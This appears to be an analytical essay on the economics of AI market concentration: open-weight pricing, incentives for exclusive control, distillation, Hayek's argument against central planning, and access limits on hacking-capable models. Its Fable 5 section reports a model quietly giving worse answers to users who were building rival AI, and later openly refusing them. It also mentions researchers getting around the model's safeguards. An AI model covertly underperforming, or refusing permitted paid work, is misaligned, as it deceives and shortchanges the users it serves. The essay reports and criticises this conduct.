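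Most of the $24.8 billion is money that customers paid to closed developers and would have kept by switching, so the figure does not measure a loss of total surplus. Total surplus would rise only if the alternatives cost less to run, served customers better, or were cheap enough that people used more AI. In the worked example, cutting the monopolist's price from 60 to 20 saves customers 1,600 on the 40 units they already buy, which is a transfer. The 40 extra units they buy add 800 in new surplus.

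Customers may also have good reasons to pay more. Nagle and Yue suggest that benchmarks may miss qualities such as safety and style, that a company may have built its software around how one model behaves, and that a large supplier can be held legally responsible when something goes wrong. Some customers worry about the security of foreign models or little-known hosting companies. Demirer and colleagues' data support the idea that benchmarks miss something, since many customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored higher and cost nearly the same.

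Other reasons are mistakes or caution. Nagle and Yue mention customers who had not noticed better models, managers who felt safer choosing a famous name, and people who wrongly believed that using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. If mistakes explain most of the gap, closed developers' share should shrink as customers learn, and there are signs of this in 2026. Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*, reports CNBC's finding that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had at least 30% of business traffic on OpenRouter every week from early February. All open-weight models together had averaged about 20% of OpenRouter's traffic in the summer of 2025.

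An open-weight model comes close to the last row of the worked example, where the price equals the running cost. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, none of which had to recover the cost of training it. Customers gain the most from such a price, but somebody still has to pay F. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising, Korinek and Vipra explain. Companies made all the heavily used open-weight models in Nagle and Yue's data, and Nagle and Yue say it is an open question how those companies justify the expense.

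## Do developers need exclusive control to pay for frontier models?

Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. If every rival could copy it on the day of release, the developer would never recover its costs, and investors would refuse to fund the next model. Defenders of patents and copyright make the same argument.

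How much control the argument justifies depends on how long a developer needs to be alone with its model. Suppose training costs F and the model earns m a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it. From then until it becomes obsolete after T months, it earns only a share ρ of m. The lead the developer needs to break even is

L = (F/m − ρT) / (1 − ρ)

For illustration, take a model that costs $3 billion, earns $500 million a month while it leads and is obsolete after a year.

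| Share of profit kept after a rival catches up | Lead needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 25% | 4 months |
| 40% | 2 months |
| 50% | None |

A developer needs a half-year lead to recover the cost of a frontier model if its customers leave as soon as an equal model appears, but it needs no lead if it keeps half its profit after that.

### Monopoly before and after an invention

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some protection from competition drive much economic progress. Their profits pay for research, and protection lets them take risks that wouldn't make sense if rivals immediately copied every success. Schumpeter didn't expect such monopolies to last, because new products would eventually displace them.

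Kenneth Arrow replied in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention, because the new profits partly replace profits it already had. The earlier example of an AI service shows this effect when demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 20 to run, and an invention cuts that cost to 10.

| Inventor | Profit before | Profit after | Gain |
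|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 1,600 | 2,025 | 425 |
| Newcomer to a competitive market | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The newcomer charges just under its rivals' cost of 20 and sells 80 units. If the invention costs 600 to make, the newcomer will make it but the monopolist won't, even though the invention could raise total surplus by as much as 850.

The newcomer in Arrow's argument also needs exclusive control of its invention, since it would gain nothing if its rivals could use it to cut their costs too. The argument therefore counts against merging the frontier developers into one, but not against letting each keep its weights private.

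The monopolist's incentive also changes if someone else is about to make the invention. It would lose its 1,600 if the newcomer invented first, so inventing first is worth 2,025 to the monopolist, more than the 800 the newcomer would gain. A monopolist with a credible challenger may therefore invest heavily.

Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues combined the two views in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). They found that among British firms between 1973 and 1994, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argue that firms level with each other innovate to escape competition, while firms far behind give up if catching up would earn them little profit. The evidence for the curve is mixed, and in 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. If the theory is right, competition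 should encourage innovation most in close races like the one among today's frontier developers, provided that pulling ahead is still profitable.

### Who should control the improvements

Edmund Kitch made a different case for control in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977). He compared a patent to a mining claim, which gives one prospector the right to develop a site before anyone knows what is in it. The holder of a broad patent can decide who works on which improvement, so firms don't waste money racing to develop the same one. On this view, a frontier developer should control what others build on its model even after it has recovered its costs.

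Drawing on the history of several industries, Robert Merges and Richard Nelson answered in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (1990) that technologies usually advanced faster when many rivals could work on improvements than when one holder controlled them. One of their cases is early radio. The Marconi company owned the patent on the diode, a vacuum tube with two electrodes. Lee de Forest made the tube far more useful by adding a third electrode, which let it amplify a signal. In 1916 an American court held that de Forest's tube infringed Marconi's patent, but Marconi could not make the improved tube without infringing de Forest's. Neither would license the other. A follower of Kitch could blame the deadlock on divided ownership, but ownership tends to divide because improvements often come from outsiders.

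Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, use a small model to work out when control helps. Two firms could each build the same improvement to an existing invention. It costs S and is worth λ, but if both build it, each has only an even chance of the reward and loses money on average. Without an owner to coordinate them, each builds it with probability

p = 2(λ − S) / λ

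so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)². With exclusive control, the owner licenses one firm for a fee. The owner doesn't know λ, however, and may ask for too much. Suppose the improvement costs $6 million and is worth either $7 million or $11 million.

| Chance that it is worth $11 million | Improvement happens without control | Improvement happens with control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 100% |
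| 50% | 74% | 50% |

In the first row, the owner asks for a $1 million fee, which a firm can afford in either case. In the second row, the owner earns more on average by asking for $5 million, and the $7 million version never happens.

A frontier developer can't easily know what thousands of possible improvements are worth. But most customers don't have to negotiate, because developers sell access at a published price. Bargaining can fail when someone needs more than the standard service, such as the model's weights or permission to build a competing model.

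### Three natural experiments

Other companies and inventors built more on the Bell System's existing inventions after it lost exclusive control of them. Bell, which dominated American telephony, settled an antitrust suit in 1956 by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) used citations in later patents to measure how much other companies built on the 7,820 patents covered. Citations rose by 17% over five years, or about 1,000 in total. The rise was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) supports the interpretation that the settlement caused the rise. Bell's patents and similar patents from other owners had drawn citations at nearly the same rate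 until 1956, and the rates converged again around 1961, roughly when Bell's patents expired.

Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the suit was about. Bell's telephone companies bought from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a free licence was of little use to a rival manufacturer. Similarly, a free copy of an AI model would not help a start-up much if the developer also controlled the chips or the software through which customers use AI.

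Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but the loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere. Bell's case is weak evidence about incentives, because Bell was a monopoly whose profits regulators controlled, and it didn't compete in the industries that benefited. A frontier developer that had to give its weights to direct competitors would have much more to lose.

Galasso and Schankerman studied patents that a court had struck down. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit randomly assigns three judges to each case, and some judges are more inclined to invalidate patents than others. Galasso and Schankerman used this random assignment to separate the effect of invalidation from the effect of a patent's importance. Invalidation raised later citations to the patent by about 50% on average, starting two years after the decision.

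For most patents, though, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, and it came entirely from small firms building on patents that large firms had owned. Frontier AI resembles those fields because it combines many inventions with many owners. But patents that reach this court are unusually valuable, so the average patent probably blocks less follow-on work than these did.

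Control over AI models is more like the third case. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that the public Human Genome Project sequenced first with genes that the company Celera sequenced first. Celera relied on contracts instead of patents. According to Written Description's *Heidi Williams* (2011), it restricted redistribution of its data and required licences for commercial use, much as AI developers do in their terms of service. Celera lost control of each gene when the public project sequenced it again, within two years. Williams found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20–30%, and that the effect persisted after the control ended.

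A short lead can therefore do lasting damage, although a gene sequence stays useful for decades and an AI model is out of date within a year or two. The form of control also seems to matter. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important effect on later work. A patent has to disclose the invention, whereas a closed model's weights and training methods stay secret.

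All three experiments concern inventions that already existed, so they can't show how many inventions the prospect of control had prompted. But they suggest that, if all the value of an invention lay in what others built on it, control would need to produce at least 17% more inventions to make up for the lost follow-on work in the Bell case, 25–43% more in Celera's and 50% more in the court cases. Exclusive control would easily meet that threshold if nobody would train a frontier model without it, but not if developers would train almost as many anyway.

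### How long a lead lasts

An American patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of application, while a closed AI model's lead over open-weight ones lasts months. Epoch AI estimates the lead in hacking ability at 6-7 months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) have tested the preceding model, GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates, including one from a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture.

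| Source | Published in 2026 | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | 3 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months |

The lag in hacking had been 6–10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI. In its July estimate, AISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from February 2026 and earlier, which predate the unusually large gains two closed models made in April. That may be why Epoch AI's later estimate is slightly longer, though the two groups also used different tests.

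Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They found that it took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 5–6 months for the latest models built to work as agents, and that the time has roughly halved with each generation. They still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

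These lags overstate how long a developer has the market to itself, because other closed developers often catch up sooner. Keeping Anthropic's weights private doesn't stop OpenAI or Google from training an equally good model. Developers can also lose time to sell a model between finishing it and releasing it. GPT-4 came out 218 days after it was finished, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI could use it internally during those months but earned little or nothing from it.

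### Distillation

Rivals can catch up faster through distillation, which means training on the answers of a leading developer's model. They send many questions to a closed model, collect the replies and train their own model to produce similar ones. This gives them worked solutions that would be expensive to commission from experts, without access to the closed model's weights.

A frontier model's answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $40,000. A developer that trains its own model on those answers, a method called distillation, still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. Its model can also learn only the abilities that show up in the answers. Distillation therefore reduces the cost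 of following a leader much more than the cost of overtaking one.

It is unclear how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. Similarity between models' answers is weak evidence of distillation, because models also learn from public web pages that contain other models' output.

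Developers forbid distillation in their terms of service and try to detect it. OpenAI has also hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since the first one in 2024, so customers see only a summary and the final answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 declines requests that look like distillation. These measures can't prevent all distillation, because each question an imitator sends may look like an ordinary customer's, and blocking too many requests would drive away paying customers.

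### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and limited Fable 5's usefulness to people building rival models. The system card published with the model listed examples of the affected work, including designing AI chips and building the software for large training runs. When Anthropic's safeguards detected such a request, they would make the answer less effective without telling the user. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

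Anthropic said its reason was safety, because it worried about "accelerating other AI developers" whose models might be equally dangerous but less well protected. Stratechery concluded that Anthropic didn't think anyone else should be making frontier language models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse rule in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He wrote that if the aim was to slow AI down, the developer with the best model should be barred from using it for frontier research, while everyone else should be allowed to.

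On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limits visible. It would openly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell software developers why. It also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The programmer Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely, which it did not do.

Kitch's theory would support such a restriction, which lets the holder of an important invention decide who may improve on it. The incentive argument supports it only weakly. A rival that builds its next model faster does shorten the leader's lead, but the researchers Anthropic turned away were paying customers, not people copying its work for free. The restriction also weakens the pressure on the leader to keep inventing, because a leader that can slow its challengers is closer to Arrow's secure monopolist, which gains less from each improvement.

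### Investment despite fast imitation

Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, even as open-weight models have caught up faster. If short leads discouraged investment, that spending should have fallen. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has also added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its programming tool Claude Code in May 2025, while the catch-up time shortened.

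Some customers evidently stay when an equal model appears, so ρ in the formula is well above zero. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to products such as Claude Code, which make a model more useful than you would expect from its test scores. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, adds that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up on tasks that closed models could already do.

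This evidence has two weaknesses. First, investors may be betting that leads will lengthen, and they could be wrong. Stratechery notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars, and considers it a legitimate worry that they will never recover their costs. Second, both companies kept their weights private throughout, so their spending shows that a few months of control can be enough to attract investment, but not that they would have invested as much without any control.

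Developers of open-weight models come closer to testing whether exclusive control is necessary, and they pay for training in several ways. Epoch AI lists five sources of income for Chinese AI companies: consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains in advertising and cloud computing. Z.ai also has shareholders, and KrASIA reports that its shares rose more than 2,000% between its stock-market listing in January 2026 and late June. Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model in December, can earn money by renting out the computers that run it.

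Moonshot had exclusive control of Kimi K3.1 Pro for only twelve days. It began selling access on 23 October 2026, at half the price of Opus 5.5, and published the weights by 4 November, as promised. It can still sell access, but other companies can now undercut it.

These methods have paid for models close to the frontier, but have raised much less money than closed models have. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight developers also use approaches that closed developers have already shown to work, perhaps sometimes with the help of distillation, so they might slow down if closed developers stopped investing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

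### Recovering the cost and keeping control

Even if developers need some exclusive control, they don't need all of it indefinitely. In the example at the start of this section, the model earns nothing after twelve months, so keeping its weights private for longer doesn't help pay for it. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after the model came out. Releasing weights after a delay can still cost the developer revenue, because an old flagship that anyone can host competes with the developer's cheaper current models. Releasing a model with dangerous abilities could also be unacceptable, but for safety reasons rather than financial ones.

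The incentive argument best supports the right to charge for access. It also supports stopping wholesale distillation and keeping the weights secret while the model is selling, since both protect the income that pays for training. It gives much less support for refusing customers who would pay full price. Banning outside researchers from testing a model for faults would protect almost no revenue, unless the developer expected them to find something that would put customers off.

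## Does capable AI make central decisions more productive than dispersed ones?

Pooled chips, shared research and the need to recover training costs are reasons to concentrate AI development. Capable AI might also favour concentration wherever people use it. If a head office with good AI could make better decisions than a thousand local managers, the economy would produce more with control in fewer hands. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI is pushing in this direction. If they are right, AI weakens the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945).

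### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could get the information. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Each person has a little of this knowledge, often can't put it into words, and soon finds it out of date. Official statistics omit it because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

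People making local decisions also need to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek argued that they can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

Faster computers solve only part of this problem. Lange proposed that the planning board set prices by trial and error, raising them wherever there was a shortage, and a computer could do that quickly. But as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out, Hayek was concerned with discovering and communicating scattered knowledge rather than solving a known problem. For example, a baker who tries a new loaf learns something that no one had data on.

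### Who should control an asset

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig restate Hayek's argument in terms of the property-rights theory of the firm, which began with Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). Contracts can't cover everything, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher unexpectedly needs more copies of a book, the owner of the printing press can refuse to print them without a share of the profit. People make less effort when they expect to lose part of the return. Control should therefore go to the person whose effort matters most to the asset's value.

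Moving control has a drawback as well as a benefit. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power company that buys the coal mine next to its plant. The company no longer has to worry about a separate owner exploiting its dependence on the mine, but the mine's manager now needs permission to try her own ideas, so she has less reason to develop any.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) illustrates the theory with a chef and a skipper who serve a rich customer on a yacht. Each can learn a skill that costs 100 and adds 240 to the value of the cruise, but only for this customer and on this yacht. They bargain over the gains after learning the skills. A worker who needs only the customer's agreement gets half of the 240. If the other worker owns the yacht, three people have to agree and the share falls to 80, which is less than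 the 100 the skill costs.

| Owner of the yacht | Chef's return | Skipper's return | Who learns | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 120 | 80 | Chef | 140 |
| Skipper | 80 | 120 | Skipper | 140 |
| Customer | 120 | 120 | Both | 280 |

The customer should own the yacht despite learning nothing, because neither skill has any value without the customer. So control should sometimes go to whoever is indispensable. Hart adds that buying the coal mine would achieve little if its manager were irreplaceable, since she could still hold out for more money. A manager with knowledge that nobody else can use is irreplaceable in this way.

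According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Hart accepted that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had found faults in the theory's foundations. Holmstrom (1999) objects in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* that the theory explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Firms own nearly all the assets they use, and employees rarely own any.

### How AI moves the efficient place of control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's main example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and then they bargain over the profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the managers can't make a deal without headquarters, and divide the profit by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what they add across all the orders in which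 the group could assemble.

Two numbers determine the result. λ is the factor by which running the cafés jointly multiplies the return on effort. α is the share of the return on her effort that a manager could get from her own café without headquarters. If R is that return when she works with headquarters and one café, the parts of her incentive that depend on ownership are

headquarters owns: λR/6
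managers own: R/6 + αR/2

The first is larger if λ > 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could get a fifth of the return alone (α = 0.2), running the cafés jointly has to raise the return on effort by more than 60%. Headquarters also has at least as much incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more above this threshold. It can also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

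Now suppose each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café doesn't help it, because the other manager's knowledge is missing. The λ in the first expression becomes 1, and the managers should own the cafés whenever α is above zero, which is Hayek's conclusion.

The first way AI changes the result is by recording the knowledge. Software can learn from sales records, transcripts and the habits of skilled workers, and headquarters can own what it learns, so the original condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again. At a workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) said the underlying principle is to keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. Hayek thought this meant leaving decisions to the people who have the knowledge, but AI can instead move the knowledge to headquarters.

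The second way is by letting headquarters handle more information. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K)·(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can process | Joint running must multiply the return on effort by more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
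| 100 | 1.2 |

The top rows make central ownership look worse than it has to be because they compare owning all the cafés with owning none. A headquarters that can handle 25 cafés could own only 25.

A more serious limitation is that λ, the multiplier for running cafés jointly, is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much joint running adds, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the same multiplier to any combination of cafés. In their model, everyone also reaches a deal in the end, so all the cafés work together whoever owns them, and ownership changes only how hard people try beforehand. The model therefore shows when central ownership gives better incentives, but it does not test whether a central AI decides better than a local manager.

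### Qualifications and early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that would favour local control. People may remain better at reading faces, working with their hands and handling rare cases with little data. Even if AI made every decision, distance would require some to be made locally. A signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make many decisions alone. Laws can require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or therapist regardless of efficiency. Local decisions may also be better in turbulent periods. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to transfer, control could move away from the centre. But they expect these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

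Their evidence comes mostly from retailers, and much of it predates modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

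The two companies are good examples of both channels. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because a chain can also grow by buying more cheaply or building bigger stores, and a large company can still leave decisions to its branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

### Whether people hand over what they know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the transfer of knowledge as a technical matter, but it also depends on whether the people who have the knowledge are willing to share it. If a manager's bargaining power comes from what she knows, she has a good reason to keep it to herself. In an earlier paper, *Why not one big database*, Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Madnick describe resistance to sharing information at a firm that had introduced a standard tool for sharing it, with the encouragement of senior managers.

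AI may make people more reluctant to share their skills. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals do simulated work, such as negotiating a discount with a customer. An AI model turned each person's work into a reusable description of their skill. Participants were less willing to let AI systems reuse this description than to let other professionals reuse it, and those in the AI group expected to lose more influence and control. The study was small and nobody's job was at stake, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

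However, employers may not need much cooperation from workers to collect what they know. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, point out that AI assistants store prompts, corrections and examples as people work, and that the employer usually keeps them when a worker leaves. Workers who want to withhold their expertise may have to stop using the tools their jobs depend on. And according to *Hivemind* (2026), most unspoken knowledge goes unshared for innocent reasons, such as people being busy or not knowing who would find it useful. Automatic recording could collect much of this knowledge.

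Recording is less useful when people have a reason to distort what they report. A café manager who earns a bonus for beating her sales forecast gains from a low forecast. Headquarters can check her claims about past sales against the till, but the till doesn't record customers who left because the bread had run out, so headquarters has to rely on her account of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that centralisation could also weaken the incentive to invest in skills in the longer term. A manager learns a skill only if she expects to keep enough of the return. If headquarters can copy whatever she learns, she may stop learning, and the AI will have less to copy.

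### More capable local decision-makers

AI can also give local decision-makers knowledge that is usually held centrally. Goldfarb notes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, that a franchise's headquarters often has the unspoken knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. A restaurant owner with capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

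In the café model, AI of this kind raises α. If it raises the share a manager can get alone from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for central ownership rises from 1.6 to 2.8. AI that also makes joint running more valuable raises λ, so whether central or dispersed control is more efficient depends on whether α or λ rises faster. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the benefits of coordination to dominate where businesses depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb replies that platforms such as Shopify already coordinate payments and logistics for small sellers who make their own business decisions.

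The best-known workplace study fits both views. As Ekelhart and colleagues recount, a company gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained most. The company had extracted expert knowledge, as the first channel requires, but it used that knowledge to help other workers, so output rose without decisions having to move to headquarters.

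### When everyone makes the same mistake

A central decision-maker can be right more often and still cause more damage. Suppose 100 local shop managers each have an independent 10% chance of ordering the wrong stock, while a central AI has a 5% chance of getting all 100 orders wrong. The AI makes half as many mistakes on average, but the chance that at least 20 shops get the wrong stock at once is 5% with the AI and about 0.2% with the managers.

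If each wrong order costs the same, the central AI is better. But the cost may instead rise with the square of the number of wrong orders, because shops can no longer borrow stock from one another. The average cost is then 500 with the central AI and 109 with the managers.

Leaving decisions to local managers doesn't help if they all ask the same model. In Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu worried in 2023 that a large share of humanity might get its information from one model. He also stressed that Hayek's argument covered creating new information as well as using existing information. A central AI could create new information by trying different things in different shops, but its designers would have to accept that many trials would do worse than its best guess.

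### Who the centre would be

If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a café chain with good AI should own more cafés and give their managers less freedom. This doesn't imply that OpenAI should own the cafés, because their model doesn't include an AI developer. The "centre" is whoever can best use the knowledge and coordinate the business. The conditions for central ownership would be the same whether the chain subscribed to a closed AI model or ran an open-weight one on its own computers. Decisions could therefore become more centralised throughout the economy even with fifty frontier developers.

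A developer would be the efficient central decision-maker only if it could get the local knowledge and its effort mattered more to the business than the chain's. Making a good general-purpose model doesn't show that either condition is met.

Hayek's argument isn't decisive against concentrated AI development either. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. Training a frontier model depends heavily on scientific knowledge, while deciding how a hospital or a farm should use the model depends more on local knowledge. His argument is therefore stronger against controlling how AI is used than against having few developers, although the value of trying different research approaches is still a reason to have more of them.

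The property-rights theory applies more directly to control of the model itself. Suppose a hospital could spend $1.5 million adapting its software to one closed model and gain $2.4 million. If the developer could later raise its price and take half the gain, the hospital would keep only $1.2 million, less than it spent, so it wouldn't invest. It would invest if it had its own copy of the weights, but the developer would then earn less from the model and have less reason to train the next one. Which of them should have control depends on whose investment matters more. A long-term contract could protect the hospital without giving it the weights, and so could competition if switching to another developer's model were cheap.

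## Does the danger of misuse justify restricting access to the strongest models?

A developer may also want control over a model because some customers would use it to do harm. In 2026 this argument was mostly about hacking. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers can use its findings sooner. They need only one flaw and can exploit it the same day, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a fix (a "patch") and get every user to install it. If defenders get the model first, they can do some of this work before the attacks start.

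Suppose defenders need D weeks to fix a flaw everywhere, attackers need A weeks to exploit it, and defenders get the model L weeks before attackers do. The flaw is then open to attack for

W = D − A − L

weeks, or not at all if W is negative. Software companies usually wait about 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that users have time to update. If D is 13 weeks and A is one week, releasing the model to everyone at once leaves the flaw open for 12 weeks. A head start of 12 weeks closes the gap.

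The argument also depends on which mistakes a developer can undo. A developer that keeps its weights private can widen access later or shut the model off within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Let p be the chance that an early release causes a disaster that a delay would have prevented, H the harm from that disaster, and B what honest users lose by waiting. Delay is worthwhile if p·H > B. Even a small p can justify delay when H is very large, but p is zero if nobody uses the delay to prepare.

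The danger of misuse is an argument for letting the holder of a model choose its users. The argument succeeds only if the danger is real, restricting access reduces it, defenders' head start lasts long enough for them to act, the selection of users is fair, and no milder measure would be enough.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

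OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that it now had several levels of identity checks, the highest of which unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for security work. OpenAI has since offered newer versions on similar terms. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that at first only a few approved customers could use the November version, GPT-6 Cyber.

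Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, and a week later it released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request and sent questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model. Users were notified when this switch occurred, which Anthropic estimated would be in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

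On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. No developer can yet make such safeguards perfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

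The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for testing future models and earlier access to them (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

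Anthropic still offers one model under two sets of rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### What attackers would gain

There is good evidence that these models can hack. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model, though the two versions may have had different numbers of flaws. OpenAI made a better-controlled comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates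 It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 Linux flaws into working attacks, while an earlier OpenAI model with the same tools did so with 166.

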